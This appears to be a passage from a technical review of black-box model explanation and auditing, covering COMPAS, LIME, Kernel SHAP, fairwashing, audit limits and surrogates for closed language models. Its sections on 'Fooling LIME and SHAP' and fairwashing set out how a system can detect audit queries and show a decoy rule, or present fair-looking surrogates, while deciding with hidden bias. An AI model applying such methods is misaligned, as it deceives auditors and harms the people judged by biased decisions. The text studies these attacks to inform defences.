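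A Rashomon set here means the models in a chosen family that predict nearly as well as a reference model. *Model class reliance* is the lowest and highest reliance on an input among those models. Fisher and colleagues used a flexible family of curved functions to predict the COMPAS violent recidivism score of 3,373 Black and white defendants, and they included models in the set if their error was at most about 10% above the reference model's.

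| Inputs scrambled together | Reference model | Range across good models | 95% interval for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, prior offences, felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

So some good models of the score do not use race or sex at all, while in others the error grows by as much as 56% without them. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play at most a modest role, and possibly none, and matter less than age and criminal record. This conclusion is more cautious than ProPublica's or the reconstruction's, and easier to defend. It does not isolate race, because the range is for race and sex together. In ProPublica's regression on the same violent score, women had much lower odds of a higher-risk score than men, so some of the reliance may come from sex.

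The range applies to COMPAS only if the family contains at least one accurate model that relies on race and sex exactly as much as COMPAS relies on them or on stand-ins missing from the data. Nobody can test that without the COMPAS formula. Fisher and colleagues tried the method on simulated data, using straight-line models for a curved relationship. The range usually contained the true value when the curve was moderate but missed it too often when the curve was strong. Most of the misses happened because the family contained no accurate model with the right reliance.

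### Northpointe's replies

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the charge of racial bias and called ProPublica's regression models misspecified. Two years later the company, by then called equivant, disputed a *Science Advances* article that described COMPAS as using 137 inputs. Its *Official Response to Science Advances* called this highly misleading, saying that most of the 137 items assess what a person needs and that the risk assessment has "six inputs only". That number depends on what is treated as an input. The printed formula for the violent score has five terms, but three are subscales that draw on 26 questionnaire items.

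Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza answered the reconstruction for the company in a 2020 commentary. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, quote and answer their main points:

- **The formula.** Jackson and Mendoza called the printed formula an informal description and said that "appropriate variable transformations" were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues replied that it is an equation, and took the remark as a sign that COMPAS does transform age, as they had conjectured.
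- **Age at first arrest.** To show that the spline had removed the effect of age, Rudin and colleagues had predicted the remainder with and without current age and found almost no difference. Jackson and Mendoza pointed out that age at first arrest was among the inputs both times. A model could use it to recover much of the missing information. Rudin and colleagues answered that they had looked for an effect of age at first arrest and found none.
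- **Arrests and charges.** Jackson and Mendoza said that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the reconstruction had counted charges. Rudin and colleagues redid their plots with arrests, and a somewhat clearer lower edge appeared for criminal history.
- **The 137 variables.** Rudin and colleagues accepted that the violent score uses at most 26, but asked why the company collects the rest if it doesn't need them.

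Jackson and Mendoza also wrote that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables and scoring. Rudin and colleagues replied that defendants don't have this access, and added that Northpointe was now trying to make the model public under a patent. Publication would settle most of the dispute about the formula, but not who should bear the burden of proof until then.

### Did the reconstruction misdescribe COMPAS too?

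The surrogate probably made criminal history look unimportant to COMPAS because it was fitted to the wrong version of that input. In the original study, Rudin and colleagues found that past charges predicted the remainder surprisingly badly, and concluded that COMPAS depends only weakly on criminal history. They noted that one possible reason was a difference in how the county calculates these items. After switching from charges to arrests, they wrote that cleaner data might make it possible to recover the dependence. The race test for the general score had used the same charge counts, so its result is also less secure than it first appeared.

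The same doubt applies to a more alarming claim by Rudin and colleagues, that some very low violence scores must come from wrong or missing data. They found such scores among people with long records, including one with 22 arrests who scored 1, and argued that nothing in the formula could offset such a record. Data errors do happen, and Glenn Rodríguez lost a parole decision after a mistake in his COMPAS form. But the low scores are impossible without such errors only under the formula they inferred from the guide, and the company says the guide isn't a full description.

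The case is stronger on age. The curve is smooth, few people fall below it, and the company's reply is more consistent with a curve than with a straight line. But the reply doesn't specify which variables COMPAS transforms, so it doesn't confirm the spline or its slopes.

Open data helped to correct some of these mistakes. Rudin and colleagues say they could find the flaws in ProPublica's analysis only because ProPublica had published its data and code. In 2018 they wrongly wrote that the analysis had assumed a straight-line effect of age. ProPublica's published table showed three age bands, which the 2020 version of their paper describes correctly.

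### Error rates and the meaning of fairness

Nobody now claims that COMPAS takes race as a direct input. Whether it gives Black defendants higher scores through answers other than those about age and criminal record is still an open question, and answering it requires either the formula or a surrogate. ProPublica's regression is not enough to show that it does, but the reconstruction leaves the possibility open.

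The gap in error rates does not depend on the regression. Rudin and colleagues argue that the error-rate analysis is also invalid, because ProPublica controlled for age and criminal record in its regression and so apparently thought it fair for scores to depend on them. This is an objection to calling the gap unfair, and it does not change the finding that Black defendants who did not reoffend got higher-risk scores nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not reoffend.

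Much of that gap follows from the different rates of recorded reoffending, as a short calculation shows. Suppose the score worked equally well for both groups in two respects: 61% of the people it rated higher risk reoffended, and it caught 62.6% of those who went on to reoffend. These are ProPublica's figures for all defendants together. For every person caught, 0.39/0.61, or about 0.64, would be a false alarm. So the share of non-reoffenders with a higher-risk score would be

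(reoffenders ÷ non-reoffenders) × 0.626 × 0.64

There were 1,901 reoffenders and 1,795 non-reoffenders among Black defendants, which gives 42%. Among white defendants there were 966 reoffenders and 1,488 non-reoffenders, which gives 26%. The real figures were 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants.

A transparent rule can also produce a racial gap. Rudin and colleagues tested one that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and nobody else. Its false alarm rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants, because a larger share of them were young.

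COMPAS and the age rule are both objectionable if defendants who will not reoffend should face the same risk of a bad score whatever their race. There is much less wrong with COMPAS if fairness requires only that a given score mean the same chance of reoffending for everyone, since 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants rated higher risk reoffended. If Northpointe published the formula, people could see how much answers about work and schooling raise the scores of Black defendants, but they would still have to decide whether a fair score may use those answers.

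## Simple models fitted to a system's answers

The researchers who studied COMPAS had only the records of defendants whom the county had already scored. Someone who can also submit invented cases can build a surrogate by altering one real case in many ways, recording how the system's answers change, and fitting a simple formula to those answers. LIME and Kernel SHAP, two widely used explanation methods, work this way. They explain one decision at a time because a formula too simple to describe the whole system may still describe it near a single case.

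### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It needs nothing from the system except answers, and it has five steps:

1. Describe the case in parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or the patches of a photograph.
2. Make many altered copies by deleting words or greying out patches at random. For a table of numbers, change the values at random instead.
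3. Send every copy to the system and record the answer.
4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear formula to the answers, using only a handful of the parts. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where f is the system and the sum runs over the altered copies z. The term Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to infinity for any formula with more than a chosen number of words. The weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. With σ = 1, a copy at distance 1 has a weight of 0.37, and a copy at distance 2 has a weight of 0.02.

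In one example, LIME explained a prediction by a classifier that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The researchers then checked the training data and found "Posting" in 22% of the posts, 99% of them from the atheism class. The count supported LIME's explanation, which had revealed a problem that the accuracy score did not.

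Ribeiro and colleagues also described two ways the method can fail. The chosen parts may be unable to express what the system does. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of patches will explain it. And if the system's answers are highly nonlinear near the case, no linear formula will fit them. They suggested measuring how well the formula fits the altered copies and showing users the result. This is a better check than fidelity on real cases, because attributions agree to within twice the largest gap between the models only if that gap is measured over the altered inputs too. Each explanation can take thousands of queries, so some researchers run LIME on a cheaper language model than the one they want to explain.

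### Kernel SHAP

LIME sets its weights by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used game theory to find weights that give attributions with provable properties. Shapley values divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For a prediction, the calculation starts with a background case, switches its features one at a time to those of the real case, and records how much the output changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in output when that feature is switched, taken over every possible order of switching.

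Lundberg and Lee proved that these are the only additive attributions with all three of the following properties. The attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the background output. A feature missing from the case gets zero. If a model changes so that a feature contributes more, whichever other features are present, its attribution does not fall.

Trying every order takes far too long when there are many features. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression gives the same values if it has no complexity penalty and each copy has the weight

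(M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

where M is the number of features, k is how many the copy keeps from the real case, and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. This is Kernel SHAP. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) likewise treats it as one case of a general scheme for fitting simple functions around a point.

With ten features, Kernel SHAP gives a weight of 0.1 both to a copy of the input that keeps nine of them and to a copy that keeps only one. A copy that keeps five gets about a seventieth of that weight. LIME's weights only fall as copies get further from the original input, so copies with almost every feature removed get very little weight.

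When the system is linear, each Shapley value is a coefficient times the feature's distance from its average. For the denied applicant in the mortgage example, Kernel SHAP would therefore give the same figures as the hand calculation, −10 for income and −15 for debt.

LIME and Kernel SHAP can disagree when features interact, and *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) notes that the choice of weights has a significant effect on how they divide non-linear effects. Suppose a lender denies anyone who has a missed payment or a high debt ratio, and an applicant has both. Removing either problem alone still leaves a denial. A narrow LIME, which gives nearly all the weight to copies with only one feature removed, will therefore attribute almost nothing to either problem. Kernel SHAP will attribute half the denial to each, because whichever problem is added first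 turns an approval into a denial, the second adds nothing, and each comes first in half of the possible orders.

Both answers are correct. LIME's zeros mean that fixing one problem alone won't help, and SHAP's halves mean that the two problems share responsibility for the denial equally. But the zeros would mislead an applicant who took them to mean that debt played no part in the denial.

### How wide is the neighbourhood?

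The answer can also depend on how far the altered copies spread, even with a single input. Take a system that computes f(x) = x³, and explain its output at x = 0. The true slope there is 0. Now fit a straight line to points spread evenly from −h to h. The least-squares slope is the average of x × x³ divided by the average of x²:

(h⁴/5) ÷ (h²/3) = 0.6h²

| Half-width h | Slope of the fitted line |
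|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2.4 |

Each of the three lines is the best possible fit to its own window. R² doesn't help to choose between them, because the line accounts for 84% of the variation in f at every width. Finding the effect of a tiny change in x requires a narrow window, and finding the effect of moving x by 2 requires a wide one, so an explanation that gives a slope is incomplete without the width.

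In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found the same dependence in practice. They used LIME to explain a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) trained on wine measurements. Raising σ from 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the most important features. Lowering it to 0.1 gave every feature a coefficient of zero, because almost all the weight fell on the original wine, leaving too little on other points for the regression to estimate any feature's effect.

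To fix this, Gaudel and colleagues draw the copies from close by, instead of drawing them widely and then discounting the distant ones. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the coefficients approach the system's true slope. But a random forest's output is flat almost everywhere, with sudden steps, so its slope at most points is zero. They accept that an explanation this local is useless for such models, and suggest a wider neighbourhood or a surrogate made of rules.

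Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, attribute LIME's instability to the many possible ways to define a neighbourhood. They studied surrogates that divide the whole range of inputs into regions and fit one simple formula for all the inputs in each region. Anyone can inspect the boundaries between regions.

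Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, changed both LIME's sampling and its formula. LIME's default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, or about 2.7 for a wine with 13 measurements, which they say is too large to count as local. They instead drew copies of the case directly from a ball around it and fitted a function made of joined straight pieces, which can follow a bend. In tests on five datasets with three types of model and six widths, the method's average error was 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than that of LEMON, which uses the same sampling with a linear formula.

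LIME's errors in these tests were sometimes very large. For a neural network trained on breast cancer data, its error on predicted probabilities was 0.985 at the default width, whereas a surrogate that always predicted 0.5 could not have an error above 0.5. The new method's error was 0.287, and LEMON's was lower still, at 0.228.

Shrestha and colleagues tested each surrogate on new points from the neighbourhood it was meant to describe, so a low error at one neighbourhood width is no reason to prefer that width to another. They also scored the fitted curve, but a user would receive a single number per feature, calculated from the curve's coefficients.

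### Cases that could not exist

Most altered copies are unlike any real case, because the methods change features while ignoring how they go together. Kernel SHAP's usual approximation treats features as independent, so a copy of a 20-year-old defendant might keep the real age but take a background value of 30 for age at first arrest. LIME's random changes could give someone 2.6 past offences. An altered photograph of a dog may have a grey patch in place of the head.

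Training a system to do well on real records puts little constraint on its answers to impossible ones, yet the regression is fitted almost entirely to those answers. Filling in only realistic values avoids this problem but can hide which of two linked inputs the system uses.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, made LIME-style altered copies of the defendants' records in ProPublica's COMPAS data. When they projected the real and altered records onto two dimensions, the two sets of points had clearly different distributions. A program could therefore learn to detect when someone was testing it.

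### A biased classifier with innocent explanations

Slack and colleagues imagined a company that wants to deploy a biased classifier but must let regulators query it. They built such a classifier from three parts. A biased rule decided purely on a sensitive feature, which was race in two datasets and gender in the third. A decoy rule ignored that feature and used something harmless. A detector, trained on real records and altered copies, applied the biased rule to inputs that looked real and the decoy rule to all others.

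The data covered the defendants in ProPublica's records, 1,994 American communities with their crime rates, and 1,000 German loan applicants. For the first two, the decoy used an invented feature unrelated to race, and for the third it used the size of the loan payments relative to income. They built one set of classifiers against LIME and another against SHAP, then explained the decisions on held-out records. These are the results with a decoy that used one feature:

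| Dataset | LIME: sensitive feature lost first place | SHAP: sensitive feature lost first place | Agreement with the biased rule, LIME version | Agreement with the biased rule, SHAP version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities and crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% | 100% | 80% |

For one defendant, LIME gave race a coefficient of −0.42 under the openly biased rule. Under the disguised version, it gave race a coefficient of 0 and the invented feature 0.42, although race alone still decided the outcome.

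The LIME results are unambiguous because the disguised classifier gave exactly the same answers as the biased rule on real records. The SHAP results are weaker than they look. If the decoy agrees with the biased rule half the time by chance, an overall agreement of 75% means that the decoy decided about half of the real communities, so an explanation that ranked the decoy's feature first was partly right. SHAP was also harder to fool when the decoy combined two features. Race then lost first place for only 67% of defendants, because Shapley values must add up to the whole difference in output and tend to spread over several features when no single one explains it.

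Classifiers built to hide their bias from LIME did not hide it from SHAP, but those built for SHAP also worked against LIME to varying degrees. Changing LIME's kernel width didn't expose the bias. The attack failed when its detector could not distinguish real records from altered ones, so making the altered copies more realistic might help defend against it. *SHLIME* (2025) is a later attempt to prevent the attack.

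An auditor with this classifier's real decisions would have caught its bias from a table of ratings by race, without any explanation method, because it rated every Black defendant high risk and nobody else. An auditor would most want to rely on LIME or SHAP when a bias is subtler and mixed with legitimate reasons, which would make it harder to find by counting.

### Fairwashing

A company can also leave its system unchanged and choose a surrogate that makes the system look better than it is. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) define the term as promoting the false impression that a model respects some ethical value. They imagine people suing a company over unfair decisions. The company responds with a short list of rules that reproduces most of the decisions but treats demographic groups more equally than the real model does.

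Their program, LaundryML, searches for such lists. It scores each candidate by

(1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × gap between groups + λ × number of rules

and keeps the best 50. A larger β puts more emphasis on looking fair. The gap is the difference between the two groups' rates of favourable predictions. Among all the lists they produced, Aïvodji and colleagues kept those with no more than half the model's gap, and then picked the one that agreed with the model most often.

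On American census data, the model's predictions of high income had a gap of 13 percentage points between men and women. The chosen rules agreed with 90.8% of those predictions but had a gap of only 5.8 points. On ProPublica's data, the gap by race was 17 points in the model's predictions and 8 in the rules', but the rules agreed with only 74.8% of the predictions, which should make a careful reader suspicious.

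Explaining one decision at a time was easier still. For each of 2,634 women with an unfavourable prediction, the search with β = 0.9 found a list that gave her the same prediction and had no gap among similar people.

High fidelity does little to prevent a surrogate from hiding a gap in approval rates between groups. Suppose two groups are the same size and a system approves 30% of one and 17% of the other. A surrogate that approves an extra 13% of the second group has no gap, yet it disagrees with the system on only 6.5% of people. In general, a surrogate can hide a gap of d between two equal groups by disagreeing with the system on d/2 of all people. Readable rules can't always pick out exactly the right people, so hiding the gap will usually take more disagreement than this.

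The same team's later study, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, covered four datasets and several types of model. In every case, a simple logistic regression could have less than half the model's unfairness and still match more than 92% of its predictions on the census data, 96% on bank marketing, 81% on ProPublica's data and 90% on credit-card defaults. Updating the model would not necessarily expose these surrogates. One built for a neural network matched 95% of its predictions and 93% to 95% of those made by three other types of model, presumably because models trained on the same data mostly agree with one another.

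Aïvodji and colleagues therefore recommend that an auditor fix a level of fidelity and compute the lowest and highest unfairness among all surrogates that reach it, much as Fisher and colleagues did for reliance on race and sex. If the range runs from very fair to very unfair, a single fair-looking surrogate is no evidence about the system. The range was wider for the census data than for ProPublica's.

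An auditor who has the decisions for both groups can measure the gap by counting, without a surrogate. Fairwashing is more dangerous for people who receive an explanation and never see anyone else's decision. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could tell a rejected applicant "you would have got the loan if your income were twice as high" and leave out that belonging to the other group would have had the same effect. Both statements may be true of the model, so checking the one the applicant received would not reveal the deception.

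### Can the recipients check their explanations?

Rejected applicants could pool the decisions and explanations they received and look for contradictions. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (NeurIPS 2024), Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg worked out how many cases the applicants would need. They treat a local explanation as a region around a person and a simple rule that is supposed to match the system inside it, such as "applicants within this range of your income and debt are denied." The explanation is bad if the rule doesn't match the system's decisions for too large a share of the people in the region.

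The auditor receives a random sample of people with their decisions and explanations, and wants to estimate how many of the explanations are bad. The auditor cannot choose whom to ask about, submit invented cases or look inside the system. To check one explanation, the auditor needs other people from the sample who fall in the region it applies to. If that region covers one applicant in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 will contain an average of 0.1 such applicants, and the auditor would need a sample of about 100,000 to expect ten.

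Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that the required sample grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population in the smallest region. With too few cases, any method the auditor uses will give a wrong estimate at least a third of the time for some system and some set of explanations. They also proved that a sample of about that size is enough, so auditing is feasible when the regions are large.

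The region that a simple rule covers can easily be tiny when there are many features. In one of the paper's examples, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the system puts the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in another. A linear rule for a ball-shaped region around a point on the outer sphere is either wrong for at least a sixth of the people in the region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one person in a billion.

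The theorem describes the worst case for systems with yes-or-no answers. It does not cover SHAP, whose attributions come with no region. For small tables of data, some methods give regions large enough to check. Passing the check would not make an explanation trustworthy, because an explanation can match the system locally and still mislead in other ways.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that outsiders need an auditor with more access. For example, an auditor allowed to submit invented cases could fill even a tiny region with tests. But a system like the one Slack and colleagues built could detect the tests and answer them differently.

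### Proving which model produced the explanation

A bank that keeps its model secret could decide loans with one model and compute explanations on another. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to rule this out. The bank first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. Each customer then receives a decision, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof showing that the bank ran LIME correctly on the committed model, without revealing anything else about the weights.

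LIME's result depends on random copies, so a dishonest bank might rerun it until it liked the result. In ExpProof, the bank commits to one random number and the customer supplies another, and together these determine the copies. The bank also has to fix settings such as the width in advance. To save time, the proof checks that the bank's solution to the regression is close enough to the best possible one, rather than repeating the regression.

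Yadav and colleagues tested small neural networks and random forests on three standard datasets. For the networks, a proof for ordinary LIME took at most about a minute and a half to produce and 0.12 seconds to check. They also tried a variant that first looks for the nearest case with the opposite decision and explains the system there, because far from a decision boundary every altered copy of a case gets the same answer. Proofs for this variant took almost five minutes. The networks had only two layers of 16 units, so we can infer little about large models from these times.

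The proof shows which model the bank explained, but not that the explanation is faithful. For f(x) = x³ at x = 0, a bank that had committed to a half-width of 2 could prove that LIME's answer is 2.4, although the slope there is 0. Yadav and colleagues also point out that a bank can train a model to produce innocent explanations while making biased decisions, and a proof for that model would be valid. Because ExpProof makes the architecture public, outsiders might notice an obvious switch between two rules, but not a single network trained to behave the same way. Preventing this deception would take a further proof about how the bank trained the model.

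### A blinded test with planted flaws

Researchers can test these audits properly when they know what is wrong with the system. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, did this in November 2026 with models trained on the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in the 1990s. They trained four types of model to predict two outcomes: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months. From each of these eight clean models they made three flawed copies, each with one planted flaw:

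- **An under-predicted subgroup.** The model lowered its log-odds by 1 for 6% to 13% of patients, which would turn a predicted risk of 50% into 27%.
- **A reversed risk factor.** For example, a symptom that ought to raise the predicted risk lowered it.
- **An implausible step.** The predicted risk jumped at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay since the stroke.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could send invented patients to a model and receive predictions, but it could not see the model's weights and was not told which models had flaws. Each time, it had to write a surrogate formula and list the model's problems in a form a program could check. Liu and Yang had fixed the main rules for judging before any audit began.

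The surrogates were accurate on later patients from the trial, accounting for 97.6% of the variation in the models' log-odds, compared with 95.9% for a conventional formula that Liu and Yang fitted themselves. Their average error was 0.126, or about three percentage points for a patient with a risk near 50%, compared with 0.186 for the conventional formula. Neural networks were the hardest to describe, with an average error of 0.269. Access to the weights of two networks improved the fit only slightly. But the typical surrogate had 128 terms, three times as many as the conventional formula, so a doctor could not understand it quickly.

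Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, three for each of 24 models. The three audits of a model always agreed, so the result amounts to 23 flaws found in 24 models. The flaw it missed was the smallest of the reversed risk factors. A script that Liu and Yang had written to look for these three kinds of flaw found all 24. The comparison favours the script, which had a list of the established risk factors, but Astra's instructions had also named the three kinds of flaw. The audits don't show how well Astra would find a kind that its instructions didn't name.

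These flaws were also easier to find than the bias that Slack and colleagues hid, because they affected both real and invented patients. The experiment shows that queries can reveal a lot about a system that behaves the same way in testing as in use.

The lists of problems were much less reliable than the surrogates. Of the 1,089 reports that the program could check, 60% failed. Most of these described something that was present in the model but too small to pass the check, typically one of the many small steps in tree-based models. About 15% of all checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. Astra ranked the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 audits that found it. This ranking would help readers if Astra had not also reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of clean models.

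Liu and Yang also asked Astra for relationships in the clean models that doctors would not expect, and checked whether these held in patients who joined the trial later. Of the 601 relationships, only 11% held, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. Astra had described the models accurately, but much of what it described was noise the models had learned from the earlier patients.

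## Open language models used to explain closed ones

Companies charge for every query to a closed language model and keep its weights secret, so researchers often study an open model and apply the result to the closed one. Two studies from 2026 tested this substitution and seem to disagree. Chlenski and colleagues found that models that give the same answer often base it on different parts of the text. Liu, Yu and colleagues, in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, reported that explanations computed on a small open model keep over 90% of the fidelity of explanations computed on the target model.

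### Measuring reasons through an API

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest few. Chlenski and colleagues used these to measure how strongly a model favours one answer to a true-or-false question:

log-odds = log P(true) − log P(false)

If a model gives "true" a probability of 80% and "false" a probability of 10%, its log-odds are log 8, or about 2.1. Log-odds of zero mean that the two answers are equally probable.

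To measure how much a sentence in the prompt contributes, they deleted it, ran the prompt again and subtracted the new log-odds from the old. If both probabilities are 40% after the deletion, the log-odds have fallen from 2.1 to 0, so the sentence's *leave-one-out attribution* is 2.1. A negative attribution means that the sentence pulled the model towards "false". Each deletion is an intervention on the model itself and requires no access to the weights.

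Log-odds also have a simple relation to the model's internals. The last layer of the network holds a list of numbers, z, and each token t has a fixed list of its own, u(t). The log-probability of a token is z · u(t) − C, where C is the same for every token. C cancels in the subtraction:

log-odds = z · [u(true) − u(false)]

An attribution therefore measures how far a deletion moved the last layer in one particular direction. A deletion can cause equally large internal changes in two models whose attributions are very different, because movement in any other direction doesn't affect them.

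Chlenski and colleagues compare a surrogate model with its target at four levels. Prediction fidelity compares their log-odds, and attribution fidelity compares their attributions. Mechanistic fidelity compares internal quantities such as attention, which requires access to both models' weights. Cross-level fidelity measures how well the surrogate's internals predict the target's attributions, so only the surrogate has to be open. For true-or-false questions, each score is the r² of a linear fit predicting one model's values from the other's.

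### What eleven models agreed on

The eleven models were four from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, four from Meta's Llama family, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The main test was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a short passage. Across the 55 pairs of models, the median r² was 0.718 for predictions, 0.451 for attributions computed by deleting sentences, and 0.168 for those computed by deleting single words. Among pairs of an open model and one reached through an API, the median for sentence deletion was 0.404, and no pair scored above 0.555.

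Part of the 0.451 comes from the question, because deleting it weakens whatever answer both models had given. The researchers shuffled one model's attributions among segments that had the same role and position in the prompt and came from prompts with the same pair of answers. This destroyed any agreement about what the segments contained, but an r² of 0.175 remained. Counting only sentences from the passage gives a cleaner result, an r² of 0.404 that falls to 0.017 after shuffling. The researchers also ran every model five more times and calculated that random variation between runs would still allow every pair to reach at least 0.913, so randomness explains almost none of the shortfall from perfect agreement.

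The models agreed much less about a different intervention, changing the instructions in the system prompt. On 400 items from ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, Chlenski and colleagues replaced the original instructions with ten alternatives and recorded how each model's log-odds shifted. The average r² between two models' shifts was 0.092. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, whose predictions agreed at 0.84, it was 0.095. One model's response to new instructions is therefore a poor guide to another's. Instructions optimised for one model lowered the accuracy of the others by 1.4 percentage points on average.

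The models with accessible weights distributed their attention over the segments of a prompt in nearly the same way, with a median r² of 0.904. But one model's attention accounted for only 0.002 of the variation in another's attributions. This figure slightly understates the relationship, because attention is never negative and so cannot show whether a sentence favours "true" or "false". Attention accounted for about 0.20 of the variation in the size of the attributions, partly because the question gets the most attention and also matters most. For passage sentences, the figure was 0.12 to 0.14.

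Chlenski and colleagues describe an "access–validity inversion". The signals that require access to the weights agree best across models, but they are worse evidence of what drives an answer than deletions that anyone can make through an API.

### How much of the agreement is about the answer?

In an earlier abstract, Chlenski and colleagues wrote that prediction fidelity "substantially overstates" agreement in behaviour. The latest version qualifies that claim because the two figures, 0.718 and 0.451, are on different scales.

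Suppose two models have log-odds that average +5 on questions whose answer is true and −5 on the others, with a standard deviation of 1 around each average, and that the two models' deviations are unrelated. If half the answers are true, the r² over all the questions is (25/26)², or 0.92, although within each half it is zero. Nearly all the measured agreement comes from both models separating true answers from false ones. This raises agreement between the models' attributions much less, because each attribution is a difference between two log-odds for the same question, so the +5 or −5 cancels.

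Chlenski and colleagues therefore recalculated both medians for questions with the same correct answer:

| Questions | Predictions | Sentence attributions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is true | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is false | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| True, and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| False, and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The gap narrows or disappears among questions with the same correct answer, and it reverses among those that both models get right. The reversal doesn't mean the models agree more about reasons than about answers, because they give the same answer to every one of these questions. The prediction score then reflects only how sure each model is, and limiting the log-odds to one side of zero tends to lower any correlation.

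The attribution score itself stays between about 0.43 and 0.56 however the questions are divided. Roughly half the variation in one model's attributions has no counterpart in the other's. Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a surrogate, because pairs that scored higher on it nearly always scored higher on attributions too (a rank correlation of 0.94).

### Qwen 2.5-14B in place of GPT-4o

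An average like this can hide questions on which a surrogate works well. Chlenski and colleagues looked for such questions using Qwen 2.5-14B, the best open surrogate for GPT-4o. For each question, they measured how much Qwen's answer weakened when they deleted each sentence of the passage, and called the largest drop the question's *support*. High support means the answer depends heavily on a single sentence.

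In the third of questions with the highest support, the sentence that mattered most to Qwen also mattered most to GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 47% in the other two-thirds. On the high-support questions, picking a sentence at random would have matched GPT-4o 29% of the time, and picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have matched 63% of the time. Much of the success therefore comes from questions that are easy to trace to a sentence, but Qwen still does better than word matching. An auditor can calculate support before querying GPT-4o.

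A model can be very sure of an answer without relying on any one sentence, and Qwen's greater confidence did not predict more frequent matches with the closed models. When the researchers split the questions by the size of Qwen's log-odds instead, it matched the closed models slightly less often on the most confident third (57%) than on the rest (61%).

The method works mainly when the passage states the answer outright. Qwen answered "true" to more than four-fifths of the high-support questions. High support helped much less on questions Qwen answered "false", because those answers often depend on what the passage leaves out, which deleting text cannot reveal.

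The surrogate also fails on many of the cases an auditor would most want to understand. When a closed model was wrong and Qwen was right, the two had the same top sentence on only 40% to 49% of the high-support questions, depending on the closed model. When both gave the same wrong answer, the figure was 66% to 80%. A surrogate can help explain an error it shares, but the auditor first has to check that both models made the same error.

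### Screening a cheaper model

Liu and colleagues mainly wanted to save money. They used LIME and Kernel SHAP with 1,000 altered copies of each input, so explaining 50 GPT-4o answers directly would take 50,000 queries and cost over $100. They instead computed the explanations on a small open model, which they call a proxy, but only after two checks.

The researchers run the first check once for each task, on a sample of inputs for which the proxy and the target give the same answer. For each input, LIME fits one formula to the proxy's answers on the altered copies and another to the target's. The researchers then count how often each formula predicts the *target's* answers on such copies, and they require the proxy's formula to do at least 90% as well on average. For example, if the target's own formula is right on 90% of the copies, the proxy's must be right on at least 81%.

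The test calculates a 95% confidence interval for the average margin after each input. The proxy passes once the whole interval is above zero and fails once the whole interval is below. It also fails if the interval still includes zero after 50 inputs. Checking after every input makes a poor proxy more likely to pass than the 95% level suggests, but this did little harm in practice. About 99% of the passes were correct, and the wrongly passed proxies still averaged over 89% of the target's own fidelity.

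The second check compares the two models' answers on every new input. If the answers match, the user gets the proxy's explanation; otherwise, the user pays for one computed on the target.

For GPT-4o, this procedure cost 9.5% as much as explaining every answer directly, averaged over three tasks. The preprint by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had put the cost at about 11%. The 9.5% figure leaves out the cost of running a proxy on the user's own hardware. With the best paid proxies, their figures imply a cost of about 13%. Savings were smallest on multiple-choice exam questions, where the cost was about 18% even when the proxy was counted as free.

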